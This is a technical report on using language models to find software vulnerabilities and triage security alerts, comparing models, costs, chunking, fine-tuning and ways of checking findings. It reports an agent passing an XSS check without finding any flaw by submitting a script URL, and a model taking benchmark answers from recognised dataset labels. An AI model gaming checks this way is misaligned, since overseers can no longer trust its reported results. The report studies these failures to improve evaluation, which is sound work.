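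Dividing the input into bigger pieces splits fewer flaws across pieces, but each piece contains more unrelated material. *HSMLog* (2026), a system that looks for unusual events in the logs of devices that protect encryption keys, detected fewer incidents when its observation window grew beyond a certain size.

Splitting files into pieces can raise recall but lower precision. When Sovrano and colleagues did this, recall rose by an average of 37% in relative terms. GPT-4o's recall for SQL injection went from 51% to 65%. But they prompted the models for one suspicious line per input, so a file in ten pieces allowed up to ten guesses, which may explain some of the gain. Models also flagged safe SQL commands because the step that made the text harmless was in another piece.

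False findings add up in logs too. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues split one set of logs into 400-line pieces and counted an attack as caught if the model flagged any of its pieces. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught all five attacks but also flagged 116 of 145 harmless pieces (80%). Each attack's logs made three to seven pieces, so a program that flagged 80% of pieces at random would catch all five attacks about 99% of the time.

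GPT-5 also caught all five and flagged only 12 harmless pieces (8.3%). But the longest harmless log, which covers just one minute on one computer, makes 28 pieces. If the errors were independent, GPT-5 would raise at least one false alarm in 91% of logs that long. A chunking test should therefore report false alarms for the whole input as well as for each piece. This test also left out the alerts that chunking is most likely to split, those whose evidence spans very long periods.

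### Does more of the surrounding code help?

Some flaws are impossible to judge from one function alone. In the libgit2 library, one function could report success while returning an empty pointer, and another then used the pointer without checking it, though each function looks reasonable by itself. Missing code can also cause false findings. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) describes a project with its own function for resizing memory. Without that function's code, a model may treat it as failing in the same way as the standard one and report a flaw in safe code.

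*Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (Lira, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adding related functions helps models detect vulnerabilities. The researchers gave four inexpensive models vulnerable functions in C, C++ and Python, either alone, with the functions they call (callees), or with the functions that call them (callers). The table shows the share of C functions that each model classified as vulnerable.

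| Model | Function alone | With callees | With callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.4% | 95.8% | 96.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 90.5% | 84.3% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 75.6% | 51.0% | 68.8% |

GPT-4.1 Mini scored about 25 percentage points lower when callees were added, which doubled the average C prompt from 2,367 to 4,785 tokens. Some of that drop comes from comparing different functions, because the researchers could not extract callees for every function. On the 237 functions across all three languages that had versions with and without callees, the model's score fell about 20 points, from 73.8% to 54.0%.

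Gemini's 99.4% is weak evidence of skill because every function in the test was vulnerable, so a program that always answered "vulnerable" would score 100%. The losses are also hard to interpret. A model that sees more code may become less willing to flag functions, and so correctly clear more safe ones too, but the test included no safe functions to measure this.

The explanations provide some evidence that the models recognised real flaws. One person checked a sample and gave 243 of Claude Haiku's 251 explanations full marks for correctness. But GPT-4.1 Mini also got full marks for 91% of its sample, although it had called only 76% of all functions vulnerable, so the sample probably over-represented flaws that it had detected.

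The results are different for pairs of vulnerable and repaired code. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) describes a test called JITVUL, in which agents that fetched callers and callees as needed were better than models without an agent at telling the two versions apart. Those models often had higher F1 scores, but, as with PrimeVul's pairs, a model can get a respectable F1 score by flagging everything.

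Lira and colleagues' study tests the effect of added code, but even its longer prompts averaged under 5,000 tokens, so its results don't show what happens at 400,000 tokens.

### Why two papers can't isolate length

Comparing a paper that used short texts with one that used long ones doesn't isolate the effect of length. For example, precision was higher in the earlier studies of short threat-report extracts than in Mezzi and colleagues' test of full reports, but the studies also used different models, facts, prompts and reference sets. The full reports also weren't long by current standards, at roughly 4,000 tokens on average.

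A fair test of length would give the same model the relevant paragraph alone and then the whole report, with the same question and reference answer. The hunting test with up to 135,000 log records can't isolate the effect of length either, because the model also had to decide what to search for.

### A suite that changes one thing at a time

Liu keeps the length and the position of the evidence fixed while changing only the material around it. A company could apply this method to 60 known flaws from its own code, each with its repaired version:

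| Version | Length in tokens | Where the flaw is | Look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 8,000 | Fills most of the input | None |
| Longer | 100,000, 400,000 and 800,000 | Middle | None |
| Moved | 400,000 | Start, then end | None |
| Spread out | 400,000 | Source near the start, sink near the end | None |
| Crowded | 400,000 | Middle | 10, then 100 |

The short version has to contain all the code needed to judge the flaw. Otherwise, the longer versions would add evidence as well as filler. The filler should be real files from the same project that have nothing to do with the flaw. Blank space is a poor substitute. In one of Liu's experiments, adding blank space cut a small model's score on a general-knowledge test from 59% to 36%, while adding the same amount of neutral text cut the score only to 57.5%.

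Look-alikes for the shop's flaw would be SQL commands that are safe because they send the customer's text separately from the command itself. They should replace filler so that the length stays at 400,000 tokens. Somebody has to check that none of them contains a real flaw, or the test will have the same problem as Liu's second river code.

The same design works for other inputs. In a threat report, the look-alikes would be CVE numbers that other attackers used, and the question would name the campaign so that only one answer is right. In a log, the look-alikes would be harmless events such as the O'Reilly search. Moving an event in a log would change its time, so testers should leave the attack as it is and add harmless records before or after it.

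Contamination is another reason to use the company's own code. *LCM* (2026) reports that in a public long-input test, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the original dataset and took the answer from its labels.

The nine versions of each of the 60 flaws and 60 repairs make 1,080 inputs, totaling about 397 million tokens. One run would cost about $4,000 at OpenAI's standard input price for GPT-6 Astra.

The team should compare the model's result on each long version with its result on the short version of the same flaw. Suppose the model finds 54 of the 60 flaws in the short versions and 42 at 400,000 tokens, so recall falls from 90% to 70%. If it missed 15 flaws that it had found in the short versions and found three that it had missed, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But many individual answers change between identical runs, so the team should also run the short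 versions several times to see how many flaws are found in one run and missed in another.

Results on the repaired versions help show why a model fails on longer inputs. If it misses more flaws as the input grows and also stops flagging repaired code, it may be answering "nothing found" by default. If it flags more of the repaired code, the extra material may be making it overlook the fix.

A team can run the same suite with each of the four methods. The spread-out version should expose the weakness of chunking, and the crowded version should show whether a retrieval system picks out the wrong SQL commands. For an agent, the team should also record which files were opened, to tell whether the agent missed a flaw because it never opened the file or because it misjudged the code it read.

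The usable length is then the longest input at which the loss stays within the limit the team set beforehand. But a test with 60 flaws is too small to show that the loss is tiny. Even if the model kept all 54 of its findings at 400,000 tokens, its true loss at that length could be as high as 5.4%.

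## What does a large model buy over a small, fine-tuned or chunked one?

A large model is worth its higher price if it saves enough review time or finds enough flaws that cheaper tools miss. Token prices alone are a poor guide, because reviews usually cost more than the tokens.

### The full cost of a real flaw

The full cost includes every run of the model and a review of every report, whether the report turns out to be right or wrong:

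cost per real flaw = (model cost over all runs + number of reports × cost per review) ÷ number of real flaws

Suppose checking one report about code takes a developer an hour and costs $60. The shop has two models to choose from:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Model cost | $20 | $400 |
| Reports | 200 | 60 |
| Review cost | $12,000 | $3,600 |
| Real flaws | 20 | 24 |
| Full cost per real flaw | $601 | $167 |

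The large model's scan costs 20 times as much, but finding each real flaw costs less than a third as much because developers have 140 fewer reports to check.

The small model would become cheaper if a review cost less than about $2.09 (two minutes of the developer's time), if a filter cut the model's reports to 55 or fewer without losing any of the 20 real flaws, or if the large model's scan cost more than $10,824.

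The average cost per flaw can understate what the extra flaws cost. If the large scan cost $15,000, its average would be $775 per flaw. But if it found the same 20 flaws as the small model and four more, those four would cost $1,645 each. The shop might find that worth paying if one of them exposed every customer's orders.

### 24 configurations on one program

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* compares real prices across 24 combinations of a model and agent software. The study ran them all on one production program, a gateway that passes requests to language models. Each combination used DeepSec, one of the scanners in VulnBench 2.0, to scan about 150 files twice. The program's flaws weren't public at the time, so the models couldn't have memorised reports about them.

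Each model rechecked its own findings and discarded some. A model from a different family then reviewed the remaining findings that were new, and another step tried to confirm them with a proof of concept. Across all the runs, this process confirmed 265 different security flaws. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, found the most, with 160 in two runs (60.4%). It probably found a smaller share of all the flaws in the program, because the 265 exclude any that every configuration missed. Another 38 of the 265 (14.3%) appeared in only one model's results.

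The table shows 10 of the 24 configurations. The last column adds $60 for reviewing each security report that passed the model's own check.

| Model | Confirmed flaws per run | False or unconfirmed reports | Model cost per flaw | Full cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 121 | 15.0% | $0.87 | $71 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105.5 | 10.6% | $0.11 | $67 |
| Qwen 3.8 (27B) | 96 | 8.8% | $0.37 | $66 |
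| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95 | 5.9% | $0.87 | $65 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 93.5 | 16.8% | $0.05 | $72 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5 | 15.8% | $1.34 | $73 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 69.5 | 34.5% | $0.28 | $92 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | 50 | 5.5% | $0.50 | $64 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 46.5 | 12.8% | $2.90 | $72 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 21 | 20.8% | $0.01 | $76 |

Model costs range from $0.01 to $2.90 per flaw, but the full costs of all 24 configurations fall between $64 and $92, and most of that difference comes from false reports. For a team choosing among these models, the number of flaws each one finds therefore matters more than its model cost. Luna found 11% more flaws than the larger and more expensive Sol, and it also found more in VulnBench.

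A model's size is a poor guide to its performance. Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), found more than four times as many flaws as Gemma, which has 31 billion.

These results come from one program, and the models ran in different agent software, which may explain some of the differences. No person checked every finding. The models also reported ordinary bugs, which take time to review. GLM-5.3 reported 191 confirmed bugs per run in addition to the security flaws it found.

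Letting the models discard their own findings reduced the number of reports but lost some real problems. A later review of 1,232 discarded reports found that 680 were correct. Many of those duplicated findings the same model had kept, but discarding still lost 455 confirmed flaws and bugs, about 10% of those the models had found.

On harder targets, running the model can cost more than reviewing its reports. *Look Here, Then Decide* (De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI run that confirmed and repaired 948 flaws in the Linux kernel for $1,213,430, or about $1,280 each. At that price, a cheaper model could save a significant amount even if its reports took somewhat longer to check.

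### Does a map of the program help?

The harness study also tested whether extra information could make up for a weaker model. CodeQL, the static analyser, produced a map of each part of the program showing which functions call one another, where outside data enters and which operations are dangerous.

The headline result is a gain of 86% for Gemma but only 2% for GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four models in this experiment. These figures weight flaws by severity, from five points for a critical flaw to two for a minor one. They also combine two changes, because the runs with the map used a much better prompt as well. The better prompt listed types of flaw and explained how to recognise code that is already safe. The study ran the better prompt without the map too, which makes it possible to separate the two:

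| Model | Flaws with minimal prompt | With better prompt | With better prompt and map | Severity-weighted gain from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 13 | 21 | 25.5 | 86% |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42 | 36% |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87 | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 86.5 | 80 | 2% |

Adding the map to the better prompt helped only Gemma, and it also raised Gemma's false reports from 20.8% to 32.9%. GLM-5.1 found 41% fewer flaws with the map. Each result is the average of just two runs, and the number of flaws a model finds with the minimal prompt can change by a third from one run to the next, so Gemma's gain from the map could be partly luck.

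A second test used 21 known flaws in C and C++ files, with and without the map. All four models found one or two more flaws with it, including GPT-5.5, which went from 14 to 15. This is weak evidence that the map helps. A team with a small model should test a better prompt first, since it takes almost no effort to write and helped all four models.

### Several cheap models or one better one?

HoF-Bench tests how well ten inexpensive models do on 95 CVEs when they are told where to look. Simecek and colleagues gave each model one to seven files to examine, with a median total of 911 lines.

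GPT-5.6 Luna found 65 of the CVEs in four scans, the best result for a single model. DeepSeek V4 Flash found 62 at less than a tenth of Luna's price per token. Three cheap models sharing 12 scans found 70 for $66, while Luna's four scans cost $128. AISLE's earlier comparison ($41 against less than $1) also favored using a variety of models.

These savings look small next to the cost of reviewing the findings. The models produced three or four different findings for every CVE they found, so checking them at $60 each would cost about $200 to $250 per CVE. The $62 saved by using the mixture would pay for one review. Simecek and colleagues counted findings separately for each model, so their counts don't show how many the mixture would produce.

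The savings also depend on prices that change quickly. Luna cost $1 per million input tokens at the time of the July 2026 test. By August, its list price was $0.20, according to *The History Is the Detector* (2026). At that rate, Luna's four scans would have cost about $26, possibly less than the mixture.

Having the model do more work didn't always help either. In some runs, the model first wrote a security briefing about the files. Across the ten models, this raised successful detections from 493 to 514, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and added 424 findings. Checking the added findings at $60 each would cost $25,440, or more than $1,200 per extra detection, although some of the other findings might also be real flaws.

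The type of code mattered more than most of these choices. With the briefing, the median model found 81% of the CVEs in JavaScript but only 31% of those in C. Even the best model found only 28 of the 45 in C. Simecek and colleagues suggest that the evidence for a flaw in C often lies outside the files the model was given. They didn't test frontier models (the most capable available), so a large model might be worth its price on C code even if it adds little on JavaScript.

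*The History Is the Detector* gives another example of cheap models doing well on a narrow job, in this case checking a prepared list of suspicious places in Pillow, an image-processing library. GPT-5 mini averaged 134 findings per run for $161, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 36 for $575. According to the study, this is not a fair test of recall because its tools record findings at different stages.

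### Filtering a static analyser's alarms

Some teams use a model to decide which of a static analyser's alarms are real. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this at the Chinese technology company Tencent, using 433 alarms about three types of bug in advertising software. Tencent's reviewers had already judged 105 real and 328 false, spending 10 to 20 minutes on each.

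The best method, LLM4PFA, first uses static analysis to extract the conditions that must hold along the route to the suspected bug. The model then works out whether they can all be true at once. If one step requires a customer's basket to be empty and a later step requires it to contain an item, the program can never follow that route and the alarm is false.

| Model and method | Real bugs kept | False alarms removed | Cost per alarm | Seconds per alarm |
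|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, direct question | 83% | 26% | $0.065 | 12.8 |
| Claude Opus 4, LLM4PFA | 88% | 94% | $0.12 | 16.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, direct question | 84% | 29% | $0.0046 | 109.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, LLM4PFA | 86% | 95% | $0.0025 | 58.3 |
| Qwen-3-Coder, LLM4PFA | 79% | 98% | $0.0056 | 16.1 |

The method mattered much more than the model. With LLM4PFA, Claude cost 48 times as much as DeepSeek and kept about two more real bugs out of 105, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All three models are now out of date, but the comparison suggests that a team should improve the information it gives a model before paying for a better model.

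At $20 for a 20-minute review, checking all 433 alarms would cost $8,660. If Claude with LLM4PFA filtered the alarms first, reviewers would check about 112, for a total of about $2,290 including the model. But the filter would also discard about 13 real bugs. It saves roughly $490 for each bug it discards, so it is worth using only if a missed bug costs less than that on average.

Tencent expects at least 90% recall, and LLM4PFA did not reach that with any model tested. Du and colleagues therefore suggest replacing only one of Tencent's two rounds of review. The model's explanations also cut the time a person takes for one review from about 10 minutes to three.

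### How fine-tuning works

Fine-tuning starts with a model that somebody has already trained and continues its training on examples of one task. To teach a model alert triage, a team would show it past alerts with the right verdicts. For each example, the training software looks at p, the probability the model gave to the right answer, and calculates the loss:

loss = −ln(p)

If the model gives "pass on" a probability of 25% and that is the right verdict, the loss is 1.39. Raising the probability to 50% would cut the loss to 0.69. The software works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it:

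new value = old value − learning rate × slope of the loss

Fine-tuning uses a tiny learning rate, often well under 0.001, because large changes can destroy what the model has already learned. Another option is to leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small addition to them. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), represents the changes to a large grid of numbers as the product of two narrow grids. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million numbers, but two grids of 4,096 by 16 have only about 131,000, less than 1% as many. The model can therefore be trained on cheaper hardware.

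It is usually difficult to get enough correct answers to fine-tune a model. The company with ten attack alerts a day would collect about 3,650 in a year, but many would be of the same few types. The model would also learn any mistakes in the analysts' verdicts. The 245 threat reports in Mezzi and colleagues' study were too few to help with most facts.

*MiST* (Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues, 2026) shows how to train a security model without many human-labelled examples. The researchers collected CVE records, entries from CWE and ATT&CK, detection rules and security guides. Another model rewrote this material as textbook chapters, questions and answers, and conversations, then scored the results. The researchers discarded any text that scored below 8 out of 10 and removed material that overlapped with their tests. They trained on the rest in several stages, using one server with eight Nvidia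 B200 processors.

Fine-tuning may make a model sound more expert without making it better at finding flaws. In *Making Small Code LLMs More Efficient for Secure Code Review* (2026), three small models learned to write better-organised explanations, but their prompts already contained the verdict and the evidence. De Wachter and colleagues cite a study of Linux code in which fine-tuning changed how readily a model flagged functions but not how it told vulnerable code from safe code. A team should therefore test a fine-tuned model on pairs of vulnerable and repaired code.

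### How a fine-tuned model ages

A fine-tuned model can become outdated when the data, the original model or the attacks change. The Tencent study included four older detectors that other researchers had trained on public code. One, LineVul, labeled every alarm false, which gave it 76% accuracy but zero recall.

To benefit from a newer general model, a team that fine-tunes has to repeat its training and testing. In January 2026, the security model Foundation-Sec was still built on Llama 3.1, a general model from 2024. A company that prompts a general model without fine-tuning it can switch to a newer one in an afternoon, though it also has to repeat its tests.

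Neither kind of model knows about vulnerabilities published after its training unless the prompt includes them.

### Small security models against general ones

Small security models do well on tests where they choose from known labels. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) compares a version of Foundation-Sec with general models on picking a vulnerability's CWE type from its description and on answering multiple-choice questions about threat intelligence.

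| Model | Parameters | Right weakness type | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation-Sec Reasoning | 8 billion | 75.3% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 8 billion | 53.1% | 60.8% |
| Llama 3.3 Instruct | 70 billion | 68.4% | 69.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | about 120 billion | 71.2% | 71.4% |

Specialised training added 22 points on weakness types and put an 8-billion-parameter model ahead of GPT-OSS 120B, which is 15 times its size. But GPT-OSS 120B is far from the best general model available now. It found 52 of the 95 CVEs in HoF-Bench, compared with 65 for Luna, so beating it doesn't show that a small security model can match the best current ones.

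The first Foundation-Sec also compared well with the general models of its time. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025) put it 6.1 points ahead of the now-obsolete GPT-4o mini on weakness types and 0.8 points behind on multiple choice.

Ovadia and colleagues' results also favour specialised training. Averaged across several security tests, their 8-billion-parameter model scored 13.1 percentage points higher than its original version, and their 32-billion-parameter model scored 8.6 points higher. The relative gains they report imply that the small model's average rose from about 49% to 62% and the larger one's from 54% to 63%. Security training therefore narrowed the gap between the two sizes from about six points to about one, and the trained small model beat the untrained larger one.

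Results are less impressive when a small model has to act as an agent. In *CT0*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) trained a model with about 4 billion parameters that solved only 21.1% of the steps in a set of hacking exercises, up from 7.6% for the original model.

*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) argues for specialised models because frontier models had false-positive rates of 10% to 50% when they judged single functions. But the agents in more recent tests on whole projects did much better.

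Price is rarely a good reason to use a small model on short texts. Suppose a company wants to classify 42,000 CVE records, the number NIST handled in 2025, and each takes 1,000 tokens to read and 100 to answer. At Luna's August prices, the job would cost about $13. Confidentiality isn't a reason either, since the records are public, so a small security model would have to be more accurate to be worth the trouble.

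### Reading a model's internal state

A model may contain useful information about a flaw even when its written verdict is wrong. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and updates that list in a series of steps called layers. A probe is a small classifier trained to make predictions from those numbers.

*REVA* (Lbath and Amini, 2026) uses a probe to judge whether C and C++ functions are vulnerable. The prompt contains the function, a description of likely threats to that part of the program, a static analyser's findings and some surrounding code. The model processes the prompt once, without generating text. The probe turns the model's activations for the function's own tokens, from four layers, into a risk score. Lbath and Amini trained the probe on 3,789 pairs of vulnerable and safe functions from PrimeVul.

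Using GLM-5.3-Flash, Reva classified 60.0% of functions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. VulTriage, an agent using the same model, classified 59.2% correctly. Reva took about one second per function, and VulTriage took about six minutes. Across the three models tested, Reva cost $0.90 to $1.30 per 1,000 functions, compared with $9 to $307 for two agent systems.

Reva's false-positive rate was 40%, and its recall works out to 60%. In a set of 1,000 functions, ten of them vulnerable, it would flag six of the vulnerable functions and 396 safe ones. A developer can't review that many, and 402 functions picked at random would include about four of the vulnerable ones. This example may overstate the false alarms, because the safe functions in PrimeVul closely resemble vulnerable ones and ordinary functions should be easier to recognize as safe.

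Reva also shows that trained detectors can lose accuracy on newer code. Its accuracy fell from 66.2% on the data used to develop it to 60.0% on the final test, which contains newer code. Accuracy fell by at most 2.7 points on unfamiliar projects from the same period as the development data, so most of the drop on the final test is probably due to the code being newer.

Reading internal numbers requires access to the model itself, so Reva can't work through an ordinary commercial API.

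De Wachter and colleagues found a better use for a weak detector. Their 4-billion-parameter model scores a function in a single step, without writing an answer. It scored a vulnerable function higher than an unrelated safe one 73% of the time. When the safe function was the repaired version of the same code, this fell to 56%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

They therefore used the scores only to decide what to check first. Ordinary software searched more than 4,000 projects for suspicious code, and the model ranked the results. People and stronger coding agents then checked the top candidates and confirmed 187 flaws. In a separate test on 75 known CVEs, the ranking put the vulnerable function in the top 25 for 21%, 1.4 times as often as a random order would. The gain is modest, but the model runs on a gaming PC and scores almost ten functions a second.

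### Reading the whole input, pieces or a selection

How a team feeds text to a model can affect the price as much as the choice of model. Suppose the shop wants to ask 20 separate questions about its 400,000 tokens of code, such as whether the code allows SQL injection or lets customers see one another's orders. The table assumes $3 per million input tokens, the August list price of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a service that processes 10,000 tokens a second. It leaves out the cost and time of writing answers.

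| Method | Tokens read per question | Reading time | 20 questions, no caching | 20 questions, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input | 400,000 | 40 seconds | $24.00 | $3.48 |
| 29 overlapping pieces | 456,000 | 1.6 seconds if read in parallel | $27.36 | $3.97 |
| Retrieved selection | 10,000 | 1 second, plus the search | $0.60 | $0.60 |
| Agent that opens 30 files | 2,015,000 | 202 seconds, or 12.5 with caching | $120.90 | $18.84 |

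With prompt caching, the provider stores its calculations for the start of a prompt and reuses them when a later prompt starts the same way. The example assumes that reused tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. The code has to come first and the question last, because after a change near the start, the model must process everything that follows again. Providers delete stored calculations after a while, so the questions should follow one another quickly.

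The agent processes the most text, even though it opens less than a third of the code. It starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and opens one 4,000-token file at a time. After each file, the software resends the whole conversation, so the model processes the first file 30 times. Caching cuts the agent's bill by 84%. In *The History Is the Detector*, Luna processed 479 million tokens, which would have cost at least $96 at list price but actually cost $71, partly because the provider charged less for cached text.

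Chunking doesn't save tokens, because the model still reads everything and rereads the overlaps between chunks. But it is faster and works with a model that has a small context window. Retrieval uses by far the fewest tokens in this example, but both chunking and retrieval can miss evidence.

Selecting the right code to analyze can also narrow the gap between models. De Wachter and colleagues describe an attempt to reproduce Anthropic's Mythos findings in which both open and frontier models did better with single functions than with whole files. With single functions, an open model matched a frontier one. A large model may therefore be most useful when nobody knows which part of the code to select.

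Selecting the wrong material can cancel the savings from retrieval. If retrieval saves the shop $23 on its 20 questions but causes one extra $60 review, it costs more than reading everything.

### Running a model in-house

Some companies can't send their code or logs to an outside service, but they can run an open-weight model on their own computers. They also decide when the model changes, so a provider can't alter it after they have tested it.

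This control means using a model that is several months behind the frontier. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a lag of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

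The lag in general ability is shorter. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Companies that can't use Chinese models therefore have to wait longer.

AISI's tests measure skills such as breaking into a simulated network, so they may not predict how well a model triages alerts or reads code. In the harness study, the open-weight GLM-5.3 found more flaws than any closed model it tested, but the study didn't include the newest closed models.

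Open-weight models can also be cheaper to use through a provider. AISI calculated that, on tasks both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

A company that runs the model privately, by contrast, pays for the hardware even when it is idle. Lbath and Amini rented one Nvidia H200 processor for $3.50 an hour, which comes to $30,660 a year. One scan with Qwen 3.8 in the harness study cost about $36 through an outside provider, so a year's rent would pay for about 860 scans. A company that scans its code once a week would need a reason other than price to run its own model. One that triages thousands of alerts a day might save money, but it should first measure how many alerts its hardware can handle.

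### Which option suits which task?

The choices below assume the company can use outside services. If it can't, the best open-weight model it can run is the natural starting point for most of these tasks.

| Task | Option to test first | Reason | When to choose differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in a whole project | Two or three inexpensive current models working as agents, plus a static analyser | They find different flaws, and review costs more than the models | Try a frontier model on large C projects or if it greatly reduces false reports |
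| Screening every new function | A small model or probe that ranks functions | About a second and a tenth of a cent per function | Don't use a low score as proof that code is safe |
| Filtering static-analysis alarms | A general model with the conditions along each route | Removed 94–98% of false alarms at Tencent | Keep a human review if a missed bug is expensive |
| Rating vulnerabilities | An inexpensive general model | The texts are short, and a year's records cost little to process | Use a small security model if it is more accurate on the company's own test |
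| Reading threat reports | A general model with the whole report and a few solved examples | Most reports fit easily, and fine-tuning on 245 reports made most answers worse | Fine-tune only with many checked examples and a fixed list of answers |
| Triaging alerts | A strong general model that can search the logs | Better searching prevented most of the missed attacks in ALERT-BENCH | Use a smaller model if it misses no more attacks on the same test |
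| Hunting for intruders | The strongest available model, working as an agent on specific questions | Even Claude Opus 4.6 found few malicious events without guidance | Use retrieval or chunking when the hunter knows what to look for |

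## Can each finding be checked instead of testing the model first?

Checking every finding can make an unreliable model useful, but it can't reveal what the model missed. Those misses may not matter to a team that adds a model to its existing search for flaws, since each confirmed finding is a gain. They matter a great deal if the model closes alerts or approves releases, because the team then also relies on the model being right about the items it didn't flag.

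### The case for checking

Suppose a model reports that the shop's search box allows SQL injection. A developer can type `lamp' OR 'a'='a` into a copy of the shop and see whether other customers' orders appear. If they do, the flaw is real, even if the model finds only 10% of such flaws or gave a different answer yesterday. A test on past cases can only predict how the model will do on new ones, and that prediction may become wrong when the provider changes the model.

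A check acts as a filter. If it passes a share s of the real findings and a share f of the false ones, then

precision after the check = Ps ÷ (Ps + (1 − P)f)

recall after the check = R × s

where P and R are the precision and recall before it. The small model in the earlier cost example made 200 reports, 20 of them real, so its precision was 10%. A check that passed 90% of real findings and 5% of false ones would leave 18 real and nine false, a precision of 67%. A check that never passed a false finding would raise precision to 100%, however bad the model was. But no check can raise recall, and this one loses two real flaws.

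Checking each finding can replace testing the model first only if the checks are also cheap. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an example from Contrast Security, which sells security tools. An AI scan of 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. Most teams would therefore want software to do some of the checking before a person reviews the findings.

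### What each check establishes

| Check | What it can establish | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, second look | The model gives the same verdict again | It repeats its mistake or drops a real finding |
| Different model | The verdict doesn't depend on one model's quirks | Both models misread the code in the same way |
| Static analyser | Data can follow a certain route through the code | The analyser's rules are wrong or incomplete |
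| Proof of concept | A certain input has a certain effect | The effect is harmless or intended, or the demonstration cheats |
| Human reviewer | The flaw matters to this project | The reviewer makes a mistake or runs out of time |

Having the same model review its own findings is the easiest check, but probably the weakest. Self-review made triage worse in ALERT-BENCH, and in the harness study it discarded about 10% of the real problems the models had found.

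Cloudflare recommends using one model to find flaws and an entirely different one to validate them. This should catch errors that only one of the models makes, but someone still has to settle disagreements like the one among the three models in Echo's comparison.

A proof of concept is much stronger evidence because software can run it and observe the result. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025) explains that the program judging the result still needs careful design. For example, the program might check for a flaw that lets an attacker read any file on a server. If it accepts a single request that returns the server's list of user accounts, it lets through more false findings. Requiring a script that can fetch any file by name reduces these but rejects more real flaws.

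Models can also pass a check without finding a flaw. One of Dolan-Gavitt's checks looked for cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker makes a website run a script in a visitor's browser. An agent passed it without needing a flaw in the website, by submitting a web address that was itself a script. A safer check is to hide a long random code where only a successful attack could reach it and have the agent return it.

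Even a genuine proof of concept may not show a vulnerability. Interviewed in *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (Zorz, 2026), Peter Stöckli of GitHub Security Lab gives the example of a library function that runs commands. Running commands may be the function's purpose. The function has an exploitable flaw only if running commands is an unintended side effect and an outsider's data can reach it.

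Failing to produce a proof of concept shows even less about whether a flaw is real. For instance, the flaw in the Responsive Lightbox plug-in depends on a setting that is off by default, so an attack on a standard installation would fail.

### False assurances from a static analyser

Many tools give a model a static analyser's notes as evidence. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested whether models notice when such notes are wrong. They wrote an analyser for C and C++ that lists the risky operations in a function and the conditions the code checks before each one. They then took 916 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions from PrimeVul and had models judge them with true notes, false notes or none. The study covers 16,572 verdicts from 11 model configurations across four vendors.

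Each false note either described a check that didn't exist (a false assurance) or described an existing check as missing (a false alarm). One false assurance was that line 12 made sure a number wasn't negative, but line 12 contained only `return -1;`. A model could have refuted the false assurances by reading the function.

False assurances made some models miss more vulnerabilities. The model deepseek-chat found 75% of 83 vulnerable functions when given true notes, but 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. In a repeat of the experiment with seven new models, recall fell significantly for four of them, by 13 to 19 percentage points.

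False alarms didn't significantly reduce any model's accuracy. Deepseek-chat cleared 79% of repaired functions with them and 67% without. An alarm seems to lead the model to look for the check and find it, while an assurance gives it no reason to look. Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When the researchers asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted about the same share of both, 79% and 76%, so it could recognise most false assurances but hadn't checked for them until asked.

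Changing the instructions did not reliably help. Presenting the assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's recall from 64% to 82% on the original functions, but only from 38% to 45% on new ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Checking every note in a separate call, then showing the model which notes the code contradicted, worked better. On 300 unseen pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's recall under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model, qwen-plus, improved from 78% to 84%, which could also be due to chance.

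The separate call also wrongly rejected 45% of the true warnings about missing checks. Not every missing check is a flaw, but a team that used this step to filter warnings could discard many that point to real flaws.

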